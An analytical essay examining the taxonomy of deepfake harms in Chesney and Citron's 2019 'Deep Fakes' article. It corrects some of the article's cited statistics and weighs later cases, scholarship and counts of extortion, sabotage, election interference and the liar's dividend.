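# The Taxonomy of Harms in Chesney and Citron's "Deep Fakes" Article

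## The article, its premises and its citation record

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or audio recording of a real person, made or altered with machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples. The word first referred to pornographic videos into which hobbyists had pasted celebrities' faces. In 2019 two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, used it more broadly in *Deep Fakes: A Looming Challenge for Privacy, Democracy, and National Security*, a *California Law Review* article that tried to list all the harms deepfakes could cause. They divided these into harms to individuals or organisations and harms to society, and ended the list with the "liar's dividend", the advantage a liar gains when people who know about deepfakes doubt genuine recordings.

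Chesney, of the University of Texas, specialises in national security law and cybersecurity and co-founded the national security law website Lawfare. Citron was writing about privacy and online abuse well before deepfakes existed, including in her 2014 book *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace*. She is vice president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a non-profit that works against online abuse. The list of harms follows these two careers fairly closely, ranging from sexual exploitation and ruined reputations to covert action and war.

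### From blog post to journal

Lawfare published a first version of the argument, Chesney and Citron's *Deepfakes*, on 21 February 2018. The post contained nine one-sentence scenarios of public harm, all of which reappeared in the article with light rewording and two additions. It also contained the idea later named the liar's dividend, that awareness of deepfakes might give people "a ready excuse to disregard unwelcome evidence".

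A full-length draft, dated 14 July 2018, followed within five months. Chesney and Citron posted it a week later on SSRN, an online archive where legal scholars circulate papers before publication. It had the same categories of harm as the final article, in the same order. Some of its wording was more cautious, such as "what might be understood as" a liar's dividend, where the published text has "what we call". They also toned down a prediction of fakes that would be "nearly impossible to debunk", cutting that phrase from the corresponding sentence before publication.

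Records give different dates for the final version of Chesney and Citron's *Deep Fakes*. The University of Texas lists it under 15 October 2019, while a library record gives 1 December and places it in volume 107, pages 1753 to 1820. Citron taught at the University of Maryland when the draft appeared, at Boston University when the article was published, and later at the University of Virginia.

### The definition and the González example

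Chesney and Citron use "deep fake" for "the full range of hyper-realistic digital falsification" of images, video and audio. Taken literally, this definition would include a convincing Photoshop edit. But their technical discussion is mostly about machine learning, and without machine learning there would be little new to warn about, since people have doctored photographs for as long as photographs have existed.

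"Deep Fakes" opens with a fake that does not meet the article's own definition. Emma González survived the February 2018 shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, and became a leading voice for gun control. A *Teen Vogue* video showed González ripping up a large sheet with a bullseye on it. Someone altered a still image so that the sheet became the United States Constitution, and presented the result as genuine. The image went viral. A cruder fake of the video also circulated, and the actor Adam Baldwin shared it with a quarter of a million Twitter followers.

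Chesney and Citron give three reasons why the damage stayed limited. The real image was already circulating widely, so anyone could compare the two. Journalists were following the Parkland students closely and debunked the fakes. The fakes were also poor. The example still supports their argument, even though it does not fit their definition, because none of these protections is dependable. A video generated from scratch has no original to compare it with, journalists do not follow most victims closely, and the quality of fakes was improving fast.

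It is harder to say how much damage the fakes still did. Chesney and Citron write that many people believed them and that González "has likely suffered some degree of anguish". That is a reasonable guess, but they don't measure how many people believed the fakes or how much anguish González suffered.

### Three premises

Chesney and Citron's long list of harms follows from this episode only if fakes become more convincing, more people gain the means to make them, and audiences pass them on.

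Chesney and Citron first describe how a neural network learns. It starts with random numerical settings and adjusts them as it processes examples, until it can produce similar material. Researchers at the University of Washington had used such a network to alter video of Barack Obama, for whom plenty of training footage existed, so that he appeared to say things he had not said. Chesney and Citron expected even more from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN sets two networks against each other. The generator imitates the samples in a dataset, and the discriminator assesses the imitation. The generator uses that assessment in its next attempt, and the cycle repeats faster than any human reviewer could work.

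A GAN improves its forgeries by testing them against a detector, which affects how easily fakes can be exposed as well as how realistic they look. Chesney and Citron quote Hany Farid, a pioneer of digital forensics, who thought conclusive detection was decades away and expected forgers to build ways of defeating forensic tests into their software.

The second premise, that the tools will spread, comes from Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum's argument in *The Future of Violence* that dangerous technologies tend to spread unless they depend on a scarce input that somebody can control. Nuclear weapons, for example, require plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Deepfakes need data and know-how, and many of the people in universities and companies who have the know-how have good reasons to publish or sell it.

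Events in early 2018 gave this premise some support. A Reddit user had released a face-swapping tool, and a desktop program called FakeApp soon brought the technique to a wider public. A *New York Times* reporter gave FakeApp 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt, and got a semi-realistic video. He needed help from someone experienced in blending faces into footage to make a realistic one, in which he appeared as the television host Jimmy Kimmel. The materials were free, but skill was still scarce. The premise therefore holds only if software comes to supply the skill too, as Chesney and Citron were confident it would.

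Their third premise is that anyone could now reach a mass audience, whereas a generation earlier a handful of broadcasters and publishers had decided what reached one. Companies screened relatively little of this new traffic for accuracy. Chesney and Citron also describe *information cascades*, in which people disregard what they know themselves and go by what others seem to have established, so each repetition makes a claim look better supported. They add that people notice, remember and share negative and novel information more readily than other kinds. Finally, a *filter bubble* forms when users share what they agree with and platforms promote what their friends have shared, until most of what users see confirms what they already believed.

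As evidence of filter bubbles, Chesney and Citron cite research by Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler on the 2016 American election, which reported that people who consumed fake news almost never read an article that debunked it. A footnote adds that about 10% of the public accounted for most of this consumption. A tenth of the public is enough to start a riot or a rumour, but it does not support the claim in the main text that social media users in general live among information that confirms their beliefs.

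### Checking the Twitter study

Chesney and Citron's claim that false and novel content appeals to people rests largely on one study, and they get some of its details wrong. They write that data scientists examined 126,000 news stories shared on Twitter from 2006 to 2010, and that falsehoods reached people ten times faster than accurate stories. The study, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's *The spread of true and false news online* (*Science*, 2018), covers 2006 to 2017. The 126,000 items are cascades, unbroken chains of retweets that each go back to a single tweet. They concerned only about 2,400 separate news stories, as Science News reported. Calling the cascades "stories" is forgivable, since Vosoughi and colleagues do so in their abstract.

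The study's figure of ten concerns the depth of retweet chains, meaning the number of successive retweets from the original tweet. False news reached a depth of nineteen nearly ten times faster than true news reached a depth of ten. True news took twenty times as long as false news to reach a depth of ten. Chesney and Citron describe the speed at which a story reaches people, and the nearest figure for that is six, because true news took about six times as long as false news to reach 1,500 people.

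The rest of their account holds up better. False news was 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after Vosoughi and colleagues allowed for the original poster's followers, activity and account age. Automated accounts, or bots, accelerated true and false news about equally, so the difference came from people. Chesney and Citron nonetheless go straight on to warn that bots will escalate the spread of negative falsehoods, a claim the study gives little support. They also understate the finding on novelty by calling it a hypothesis. Vosoughi and colleagues compared the rumours with a sample of the tweets that users had been exposed to in the preceding 60 days and found that the false ones were more novel, though they did not claim that novelty caused the retweets.

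Poynter (2018), the American journalism institute, objected to headlines that applied the finding to "fake news" in general, because the main dataset holds only claims that fact-checkers had chosen to investigate. Vosoughi and colleagues had anticipated this objection and had three students judge a second set of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined. False rumours again spread further and faster. A later reanalysis, *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), suggests that true and false news spread by much the same mechanism and that falsehood is mainly more infectious, which is enough to support the premise.

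The corrections lower the figure but do not refute the premise. The inference from rumours to deepfakes is weaker. The study covers claims of every kind on a single platform and does not isolate fake video. Chesney and Citron assume that a convincing fake recording would spread at least as well as a false rumour, which seems likely, but they cite no evidence that tests this.

### The kind of evidence they offer

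Chesney and Citron took no measurements of their own. They built their case from three kinds of material. The most conspicuous is hypothetical scenarios, usually introduced with "imagine" or "could". The second is past incidents that involved no deepfake: the González image, stolen campaign documents, a mistaken missile alert, and a genuine video that embarrassed an athlete at a bad moment. In each case they ask how much worse the outcome would have been with a convincing fake. The third is social science on related subjects, such as the Twitter study. Fake sexual videos were the only category in which they could point to people already harmed by actual deepfakes.

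Arguing from scenarios is defensible in an early warning. The technology had been available to the public for only months, and waiting for data would have meant waiting until the harm was done. But a scenario can show only that a harm is possible and how it would come about, not how often it will happen. Chesney and Citron give no probabilities and almost no dates for their scenarios, yet they often state without qualification that deepfakes "will" have particular effects. A reader who wants to score these predictions first has to decide what would count as a failed one.

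### Citations and downloads

Scholars have cited the article heavily, though citation counts differ. A 2024 bibliometric study of deepfake research ranked it first in a dataset of roughly 600 papers, with 258 citations, followed by Luisa Verdoliva's review of detection methods, with 245. The article's rank partly reflects its age. When adjusted for year of publication, it scored 3.9, compared with 13.67 for a 2021 survey by Yisroel Mirsky and Wenke Lee.

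Those 258 citations are to the journal version. Other databases count citations to the SSRN version. Rankless's profile page for Robert Chesney, built on the open database OpenAlex, showed 352 in 2026, out of 493 for all his work. The search engine Scinapse showed 402 in December 2025.

Much of the discrepancy comes from how databases record citations. The draft and the published article have separate identifiers, and a database may credit a citation to either record or to a merged entry. The Rankless page has no separate entry for the journal version, so its count of 352 may omit many citations to that version. Adding the figures together could count the same citing paper more than once, because it can appear in several databases.

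The databases also differ in coverage. HeinOnline, a legal database, bases its ranking only on its own Law Journal Library, as described in *How the "Most-Cited Articles" Ranking Is Calculated (Comprehensive)*. This suits a law review article but will miss much of the computer science research that cites "Deep Fakes." Google Scholar, by contrast, includes too much. It counts theses, reports and working papers, and its totals are usually well above those of curated databases.

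According to the ABA Journal's *Women top list of most-cited law faculty, new study finds*, Citron led a 2025 ranking of American legal scholars with 3,732 citations over her career and 670 for 2019 to 2021. Both figures are totals across her articles. The ranking, Willey and Knapp's *The Top 100 Legal Scholars of 2025*, is based on citations to articles published within a three-year window. Citron's window also includes "Sexual Privacy", an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, so *Deep Fakes* must have fewer than 670 citations in that dataset.

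Boston University School of Law's *Most Popular Papers* list ranks the article first by average full-text downloads per day since posting, but gives no totals.

None of these figures shows that the predictions were right, or even that those who cited the article had read it closely. Willey and Knapp, in *How to Increase Citations to Legal Scholarship*, examined nearly 250,000 law review articles and concluded that factors other than quality probably affect citation counts. In their 2025 ranking, longer articles again did better, and this one runs to 68 pages. The bibliometric study that placed the article first misdescribes it, reporting that Chesney and Citron created a questionnaire and asked various people about criminal penalties, civil liability and economic sanctions. The article contains no questionnaire. Its abstract says "We survey a broad array of responses" and then gives a list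 that includes those three items, and the bibliometricians seem to have taken the responses for answers to a poll.

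## Harms to individuals and organisations

Chesney and Citron begin their list with harms to individuals and firms, which they divide into exploitation and sabotage. Exploitation means using a person's faked likeness to extract something from them or abuse them, while sabotage means using a fake to damage a person's or firm's reputation and prospects. The categories overlap. If a man makes a fake sex video to humiliate a former girlfriend, she may also lose a job because of it. *Deep Fakes* covers the humiliation under exploitation and the lost job under sabotage.

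Chesney and Citron sort harms by what someone does with the fake, which suits an early warning because it directs attention to who would make a fake and why. In *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) instead sort the harms of generated images into seven groups by the kind of injury, such as reputational harm, and accept that one image can cause several kinds at once.

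### Exploitation

A blackmailer with a deepfake can threaten anyone, including people with no damaging secret, who are fairly safe from ordinary blackmail. Chesney and Citron give two reasons why a victim with nothing to hide might still pay. The victim may doubt that they can prove the recording false, or they may expect to prove it eventually but fear that the correction will reach too few people or come after the damage is done. Both fears are reasonable if fakes are as convincing and falsehoods spread as quickly as Chesney and Citron assume.

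An extortionist with a deepfake might demand money, business secrets or nude images. Sextortion is extortion in which the offender threatens to release sexual images or demands them. Often the offender does both, threatening to release intimate images unless the victim sends more. Ordinarily the extortionist must first get hold of a real image, but a deepfake can be made from a few innocent photographs. A victim who gives in and sends a genuine image is worse off, because the extortionist now has an image that nobody can show to be fake. Chesney and Citron do not make this last point, but it follows from their description.

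Chesney and Citron also expected deep fakes to make false kidnapping claims more convincing. A fraudster who pretends to hold someone's relative could send the family fake video or audio of that person. The fake would need to convince only the family, and only until they paid.

Chesney and Citron deal more briefly with two other forms of exploitation. Someone might use faked scenes of non-sexual violence to threaten the person shown or people who care about them. Someone might also fake a person's endorsement of a product, an idea or a politician. In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) cites, among other misuses, a fake AI-generated endorsement by the singer Taylor Swift that Donald Trump posted in August 2024.

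Most of the discussion concerns sexual deepfakes, for which Chesney and Citron had real examples. A Reddit forum for fake sex videos of female celebrities had attracted more than 100,000 users before it closed. Private individuals were targets too. One Reddit user wanted to make a pornographic video of an ex-girlfriend but had only "lots of good photos" of her. A user of the chat service Discord described a "pretty good" video of a girl he had known at high school, made with about 380 pictures from her Instagram and Facebook accounts.

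Chesney and Citron expected most victims to be women, by analogy with cyberstalking and the publication of real intimate images without consent. They cite a 2017 survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, in which women were 1.7 times as likely as men to have suffered such publication or been threatened with it. That figure supports expecting a majority of women, but not an overwhelming one. Franks and Waldman (2019), in *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, cite a far more lopsided count from one "revenge porn" website, where 378 of 396 posts showed women and 18 showed men. The survey asked people about their own experience, including threats, while the website count covers only what users chose to post. The victims of fake pornography made for an audience probably resemble those on the website more than those in the survey. Franks and Waldman add that almost all the well-known cases up to 2019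 had involved women.

### Sabotage and the decisional chokepoint

Sabotage can happen wherever people compete, and Chesney and Citron mention work, romance, sport, business and politics. A fake might show someone stealing from a shop, using drugs or shouting racist abuse. Another might show a chief executive bribing an official and appear in time to upset a merger or a bid for a government contract. Copies are hard to remove once people have stored them in several countries, and search engines may bring them up whenever an employer or a prospective partner searches for the victim's name.

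One of Chesney and Citron's examples is a sports draft, in which professional teams take turns choosing from the year's new players. The players they choose first usually earn the most. In the example, a rival releases a compromising deepfake of a top prospect just as the draft begins. The teams have little time to check the video and have other good players to choose from, so several pass him over. By the time anyone exposes the fake, those teams cannot take back their picks. The player is chosen in a later round, or not at all, and may lose millions of dollars.

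In their discussion of elections, Chesney and Citron call this kind of situation a *decisional chokepoint*, a short period in which people make an irrevocable decision, so that a fake can do its damage before anyone exposes it. A fake aimed at a chokepoint can work even if forensic analysis would later expose it, because people only have to believe it until they decide, which may be minutes away.

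Chesney and Citron modelled the example on Laremy Tunsil, an American football prospect. Just before the 2016 draft, someone released a video of Tunsil smoking marijuana through a gas mask, which may have cost him as much as $16 million. The case is good evidence that a damaging video can change a draft even when it is released shortly beforehand, but it is weaker evidence about deepfakes, because the video was genuine and teams might react differently to one that the player immediately denounced as fake.

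Job applicants face a different danger. There is often no deadline or public scandal, and the applicant just hears nothing. Citron and Franks point out in *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (2014) that recruiters who find nude photographs of an applicant do not call to ask who posted them. Even with plenty of time, an applicant cannot rebut a fake without knowing about it.

### The hiring figures

Chesney and Citron cite a 2009 Microsoft study to show that people lose jobs because of damaging images. They report that over 90% of employers consult search results when choosing whom to hire, and that the results count against the applicant more than 77% of the time.

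Microsoft's own figures are lower. Its leaflet *Take Charge of Your Online Reputation* reports that 79% of the American hiring managers and recruiters surveyed routinely reviewed online information about applicants, and that 70% of hiring managers had rejected candidates because of what they found. MediaPost's *Your Life Could Be An Open Book*, which reproduces some of the survey's tables, puts search engine use at 78%. The numbers had gradually increased in Citron's earlier work, first in the article with Franks and then in *Addressing Cyber Harassment* (2014).

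| Account of the 2009 study | Employers or recruiters who check | Effect on candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 79% | 70% of hiring managers had rejected candidates |
| Citron and Franks | nearly 80% | rejection about 70% of the time |
| Citron | over 80% | negative result over 70% of the time |
| *Deep Fakes* | more than 90% | negative result in more than 77% of cases |

The change of unit, from recruiters to applications, matters more than the inflated percentages. Microsoft's 70% included every recruiter who had *ever* rejected someone over online information, even once. Citron and Franks misreported this as a share of applications, and *Deep Fakes* repeats the mistake. If it were true, employers would reject about three in four candidates because of what they found online.

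The underlying point still holds. All but 2% of the recruiters used at least one of the types of site in the survey, and 55% gave unsuitable photos, videos or information as a reason for rejecting candidates. But Chesney and Citron don't mention that recruiters were already somewhat or very concerned about whether what they found online was authentic. That concern might protect some deepfake victims, or it might make little difference, since a recruiter who is unsure about one applicant can choose another.

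### Harm without deception

Towards the end of their survey, Chesney and Citron write that the harm in all the preceding examples comes from using a deepfake "to convince people that fictional things really occurred". This is true of the draft, the kidnapping claim and the false endorsement, and blackmail works because the victim expects people to believe the fake. But it is not true of many sexual deepfakes. The members of the Reddit forum went there for fakes and knew what they were watching, and the women in the videos still had every reason to object.

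Sobel (2026), in *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, builds a theory on this kind of case, starting from American statutes against pornographic deepfakes. The statutes refer to "digital forgeries" and "false" images, but they typically also cover pictures that any reasonable viewer could tell from a real recording. In a review of Sobel's article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Jacob Noti-Victor explains that distributors generally can't escape liability under these statutes by labelling the image as fake. A label would usually defeat a defamation claim, which requires a false statement presented as fact. Sobel concludes that the statutes target a different wrong, described in a 2024 draft of the article as "the outrageous use of images per se".

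The theory relies on a distinction from semiotics, the study of signs. A photograph is an *index*, which records something that was in front of the camera, while a drawing is an *icon*, which resembles its subject without recording any event. A deepfake looks like an index but is an icon. On this view, a pornographic deepfake uses a person's likeness in a grossly offensive way, but need not disclose or assert any fact about them. Sobel thinks the laws are right to address this, but the argument faces a difficulty because American courts are wary of banning expression for being outrageous, and they generally refuse to punish written sexual fantasies about real people, however disturbing.

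Sobel's inference from the laws to the harm is open to question. Legislators might refuse to accept labels because people can crop them off and repost the image, so their concern would still be deception. That would explain why they drafted the laws this way, but not why a victim suffers when the label stays on.

Ross (2026) defends the rival view in *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, arguing that these images often meet the ordinary requirements of defamation because they convey the false claim that a woman posed nude or took part in pornography. For Ross, they mainly damage social and reputational interests. That is plausible for a fake that an employer believes, but Sobel has the better account of one that nobody believes. Some audiences may believe a video that others do not, so both accounts may apply to it as it spreads.

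Kirkpatrick goes further than Sobel and argues that a deepfake can wrong someone without harming them at all. The argument uses Carl Öhman's thought experiment, in which a man makes a pornographic deepfake from pictures that a woman has posted online, with technology that guarantees that nobody else, including her, will ever know of it. The deepfake does not affect her feelings, reputation or career. Kirkpatrick thinks most people would still say that the man had wronged her, and argues that he did so by violating her authority over what others do with her image. Similarly, a creditor who forges a debtor's signature on a cheque for exactly the sum owed gets only what he is due, but usurps the debtor's authority to make the payment. Admitting to the forgery would not make it permissible, and for the same reason a disclaimer does not excuse a deepfake.

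This seems to prove too much, since painters and caricaturists also use people's faces without asking. Kirkpatrick replies that painters *depict* someone through their own skill and perception, whereas deepfake software uses the person's face as raw material to *simulate* them. Sobel, by contrast, treats deepfakes as depictions. The disagreement is partly verbal, because Sobel focuses on what an image records and Kirkpatrick on how someone made it. But Kirkpatrick's distinction has the awkward implication that if a painter and a man with an app produced equally realistic pornographic pictures of the same woman, only the man with the app would have committed this particular wrong, even if both pictures distressed her equally.

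Kirkpatrick also concedes that some readers will not share the intuition about the secret deepfake, and that argument may not persuade them. Bariach and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view of harm, that most harms arise when someone distributes an image, because the person who generated it knows it is artificial.

Kirkpatrick groups Chesney and Citron with writers who explain why deepfakes are wrong by the harm they do. This has limited force as a criticism of their list, because a wrong that harms nobody does not belong in a list of harms. Sobel's point is more serious because it concerns injuries that Chesney and Citron themselves discuss.

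Sexual deepfakes can harm the people they depict even if no viewer is fooled. In their passage on exploitation, Chesney and Citron write that these fakes "force individuals into virtual sex, reducing them to sex objects", and that victims may feel humiliated and scared whether or not the maker intended it. They also write that some fakes will be weapons meant to terrorise, and will convey to victims that others can sexually abuse them at whim. Franks and Waldman likewise describe an injury to dignity that no reply can correct, although they also call deepfakes a form of deliberately deceptive speech.

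So the general claim about deception is wrong, but the account of exploitation it was meant to summarise is sound. In practice, exposing a fake quickly can protect a victim of sabotage if it happens before the decision the fake was meant to influence. It does much less for a woman whose humiliation never depended on anyone believing the video.

Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist, is one of the few real victims the article discusses. She faced a campaign of online abuse that included deepfake sex videos. She thought their makers wanted to mark her as "promiscuous" and "immoral", an attack on her reputation. Chesney and Citron also cite her experience as evidence that such videos can cause humiliation and fear.

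### Cases and counts since 2019

Several of the predicted crimes have occurred. In June 2023 the FBI warned that extortionists were turning ordinary photographs from social media into sexual images and threatening to release them. In February 2024 police in Hong Kong reported that an employee of a multinational company, later identified as the engineering firm Arup, had transferred about HK$200 million after a video meeting with deepfakes that imitated the faces and voices of senior colleagues. Chesney and Citron mentioned stealing identities for money, but their detailed examples of harm to firms all concern damage to reputation, not this kind of fraud.

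The clearest case of sabotage comes from Pikesville High School in Maryland. In January 2024 a recording circulated that seemed to capture the principal, Eric Eiswert, making racist and antisemitic remarks. Eiswert received threats and went on leave. In April, Baltimore County police charged the school's athletic director, alleging that he had made the recording with AI in retaliation for an inquiry into his handling of school money. The director later accepted a conviction for disrupting school operations without admitting guilt. The recording did its damage because it was widely believed for three months, with no draft or deadline involved. This suggests that a chokepoint is only one way a fake can be exposed too late.

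Counts of deepfakes are harder to interpret than individual cases. Kirkpatrick cites a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were non-consensual pornography. The estimate covers only videos on the internet, so it leaves out fakes sent privately to a victim, a relative or an employer.

In 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. This was 14% more than the year before, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The number of reports containing such material rose much more steeply that year, by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). A report can contain many images, so the two measures can grow at different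 rates.

IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026) reports a 26,362% rise in AI-generated child sexual abuse videos, to 3,440 in 2025. The increase is real and alarming, but the total is more informative than the percentage, which implies a starting point of just 13 videos.

IWF's *Annual Report 2025* lists 311,610 reports that its analysts confirmed as containing or leading to child sexual abuse material. That is more than 600 times the 491 reports with realistic AI material.

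These counts depend on how the charity finds its material. CEOP Education's *IWF Annual Report 2025* describes how it receives reports from the public, companies and the police, and how its staff also search for material themselves. More searching can therefore raise the total even if the amount of material online stays the same. Desmarais (2026), in *Infinite violations*, reported for Euronews that investigators find it increasingly difficult to tell synthetic images from photographs. They may therefore count some good fakes as real, which would make the total too low. Not every item is a deepfake in the sense of a fake of a real person. The videos often show real, recognisable children, but some may show invented ones.

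The same charity helps run Report Remove, a service that lets young people request the removal of sexual images of themselves. It received 1,894 submissions in 2025, up 66%. Some may have involved sextortion or deepfakes, but the total covers sexual images of any origin and does not measure either.

None of the charity's figures cover adults, although Chesney and Citron wrote mainly about adults. Victims of many of the harms they describe also have a reason to keep quiet, or no way of knowing they were harmed. People pay blackmailers to avoid attention, and a firm that has lost money to a deepfake of an executive may not want its clients to find out. Rejected job applicants seldom learn what the employer found. Reported cases therefore over-represent fakes that failed or became public, and the most successful blackmail is the least likely to be counted.

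## Harms to society, from elections to the liar's dividend

Most of the harms to society that Chesney and Citron describe depend on an audience, often a large one, whereas a blackmailer may never show a fake to anyone but the victim. They begin with eleven one-sentence scenarios, then discuss eight categories of harm in which people believe a fake, and end with the liar's dividend. The eight categories are damage to democratic debate, elections, trust in institutions, social cohesion, public safety, diplomacy, national security and journalism.

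### Debate, trust, division and panic

Citizens must agree on some facts to argue usefully about policy, and Chesney and Citron fear that deepfakes will supply each side with false ones. A debate about how to respond to climate change would then stall on whether the climate is changing. But people disputed climate change for decades without deepfakes, and a fake video cannot alter temperature records. It could more easily show a climate scientist admitting to fraud, which fits Chesney and Citron's broader point that lies can discredit the people in a debate as well as the facts.

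Fakes can erode trust in an institution by showing its staff misbehaving. Chesney and Citron imagine one video of FBI agents plotting against a member of the Trump family and another of immigration officers being cruel to a detained child. The two videos would appeal to opposite political camps, and each would have viewers who already distrusted the agency. Private organizations are vulnerable too. The Center for Medical Progress, an anti-abortion group, had already released videos of officials from Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and other reproductive health care. Planned Parenthood said the group had edited them deceptively.

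Social division and fakery can make each other worse. The more two groups dislike each other, the more readily they believe the worst of each other, and the more willing some of their members are to invent it. Russian operatives exploited such division in Houston, where they organised both a protest against radical Islam and the counter-protest. A deepfake might show a police officer shooting an unarmed person while shouting racial slurs, or a community leader calling for violence against the police.

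Chesney and Citron add that a fake video might move people to act where written words would not. Their example is "Pizzagate", in which a man took a gun into a Washington restaurant because online stories had falsely claimed that Hillary Clinton ran a child abuse ring there. Although this is good evidence that a false story can lead to violence, it does little to show that video is more likely to do so than text.

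A fake can also cause panic without setting one group against another. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, tried to convince Americans that there was a chemical disaster in Louisiana and an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta. Neither story spread far, because both lacked evidence and were easy to check. Chesney and Citron ask what would have happened if the Ebola story had come with fake audio of the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describing the outbreak and demanding a cover-up. The demand for a cover-up makes this fake particularly nasty, because an official denial would seem to confirm it.

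### Elections and the Macron leak

An election, like the sports draft, is a decisional chokepoint, but a fake must also appear early enough for voters to see it. Chesney and Citron draw their precedent from the 2017 French presidential election between Emmanuel Macron and the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen.

Jeangène Vilmer (2019) reconstructs the attack in *The “Macron Leaks” Operation*. On 3 May, two hours before the candidates' final televised debate, someone posted forged documents suggesting that Macron had a secret account in the Cayman Islands. Le Pen alluded to the rumour on air. Journalists and researchers soon exposed the forgery. On the evening of 5 May, two days before the vote, 15 gigabytes of data stolen from people around Macron, including 21,075 emails, was posted online. The hashtag #MacronLeaks appeared in almost half a million tweets within 24 hours, but Macron won with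 66.1% of the vote.

Chesney and Citron give four reasons for the failure. The attackers were careless and easy to trace. Macron's team had planted false documents in its own systems, so nobody could be sure what the attackers had taken. The material contained no real scandal, even after the attackers altered some of it. Finally, they released it early enough for the campaign and the press to point all this out.

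Jeangène Vilmer adds that the attackers misjudged their audience. They spread rumours that Macron was gay, which few French voters cared about, and they promoted the leak mostly in English, among American supporters of the far right. Macron's campaign had also been telling the public about hacking attempts for months, so the leak came as no surprise.

The two accounts differ on timing. French law bans campaigning from midnight on Friday until the polls close on Sunday evening, and Macron's team issued its statement four minutes before the ban began. Chesney and Citron think the attackers gave Macron's team too much time to respond. Jeangène Vilmer thinks they also left themselves too little, because the material had only hours to spread before the ban stopped the candidates from campaigning and restricted the press. If so, an attacker would gain little from releasing a more damning forgery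 just as the polls opened, as Chesney and Citron suggest doing, because many people would vote before they heard of it.

A deepfake would have solved some of the attackers' problems, because people can watch and share a short video faster than they can open an archive of emails, and a fake Macron could have spoken French. But it would have had to change the minds of about one voter in six to reverse the result. Chesney and Citron write that well-timed fakes are "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". This is plausible for very close elections, but almost impossible to refute because they set no deadline. They expect fakes to cast doubt on the legitimacy of many more elections than they decide.

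They also blame Russia without qualification. When Jeangène Vilmer wrote, the evidence was circumstantial and pointed to both Russian intelligence and the American far right. The French foreign ministry has since blamed APT28, a Russian military hacking group, for attempts to destabilise the 2017 elections, in *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025). This supports Chesney and Citron on who was behind the attack, though Americans did much to spread the leak.

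### Diplomacy and war

A fake can damage relations between two countries even if neither government believes it. Chesney and Citron expect the best intelligence services to judge suspicious recordings sensibly, and worry more about the public. Suppose a video appears during a summit and seems to show one leader insulting the other's country, and voters there are furious. The insulted country's intelligence officers tell their leader that the video is probably fake, but they may be unable to publish their reasons without revealing their methods, and being told it is probably fake does not calm the voters. Their leader must either sign the planned agreement and look weak, or abandon it.

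The precedent here is a 2017 hack of a Qatari news site, in which hackers planted stories that falsely quoted Qatar's emir praising Iran and showing interest in peace with Israel. Chesney and Citron think this may have fuelled the crisis between Qatar and Saudi Arabia, and that fake video "leaked" by an unnamed intelligence agency could have made the quotations more convincing. It is hard to know how much the hack mattered, because a government using a fake as a pretext for a quarrel it already wants looks, from outside, much like one giving in to public anger.

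Deception is normal in war. The Allies misled Germany about where the D-Day landings would be, and Chesney and Citron regard deepfakes as another tool for tricking an enemy commander. They see a more distinctive danger where an army operates among civilians whose support it needs, as American forces did in Iraq and Afghanistan. The two sides in such wars already disputed civilian death tolls, sometimes with falsified evidence.

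A deepfake could show American soldiers killing villagers and mocking Islam. Over time, such videos could bring the enemy recruits and civilian support. A single video could also provoke an immediate attack on nearby Americans, perhaps by an allied local soldier or police officer. The army would have trouble correcting the record because it is the accused, and its audience may already have good reasons to distrust it. An army that had really killed civilians could exploit the same difficulty of proof by calling genuine footage fake. Chesney and Citron do not make this connection in their discussion of war, where Americans are always the victims of the fake.

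Intelligence agencies face a related threat. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, public alarm put pressure on the government to restrict it. A hostile state might use fakes to create similar alarm about a programme that does not exist. It could also steal real documents, mix in forgeries, and release a deepfake that seems to confirm them.

### Journalism

Chesney and Citron expect deepfakes to make journalists more likely both to publish fake recordings by mistake and to hold back real ones.

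Some people will plant fakes to discredit a news organisation. In 2017 a woman falsely told the *Washington Post* that Roy Moore, a candidate for the United States Senate, had made her pregnant when she was a teenager. The *Post* concluded that she was apparently part of a sting operation. A convincing fake recording of Moore, which she did not have, would have seemed to corroborate her story.

Journalists can guard against fakes by checking recordings for longer and publishing fewer of them. But without a quick and reliable test of authenticity, stricter checks also delay or suppress reports of real events. This would probably most harm people whose only evidence is one phone video, with no institution to vouch for it. Stricter checks would also weaken a protection against most of the other categories of harm, since journalists often expose fakes, as they did for Emma González and Macron.

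### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron call the liar's dividend "different in kind" from the other harms because the liar persuades people to doubt something that did happen. The article describes two ways of doing this.

One way for a liar to escape an accusation is to produce an altered recording that seems to disprove it. This is risky, because an expert may expose the forgery and leave the liar worse off. The risk is smaller in a private dispute where the accuser cannot afford an expert. For example, an employer might alter the recording of a meeting in which he threatened an employee.

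The other is to call a genuine recording a deepfake. This requires no software or skill, only an audience that knows convincing fakes exist, and it leaves no forgery to analyse. Franklin Foer predicted the tactic in *The Atlantic* in May 2018, as Chesney and Citron acknowledge, though their own blog post had raised it three months earlier.

Only the bare denial differs in kind from the other harms. A liar who fakes counter-evidence still needs somebody to believe a deepfake, as a forger does in an election or a war. The harm done when an editor holds back a genuine video for fear that it is fake resembles the liar's dividend in one respect, because it can occur without anyone making a fake.

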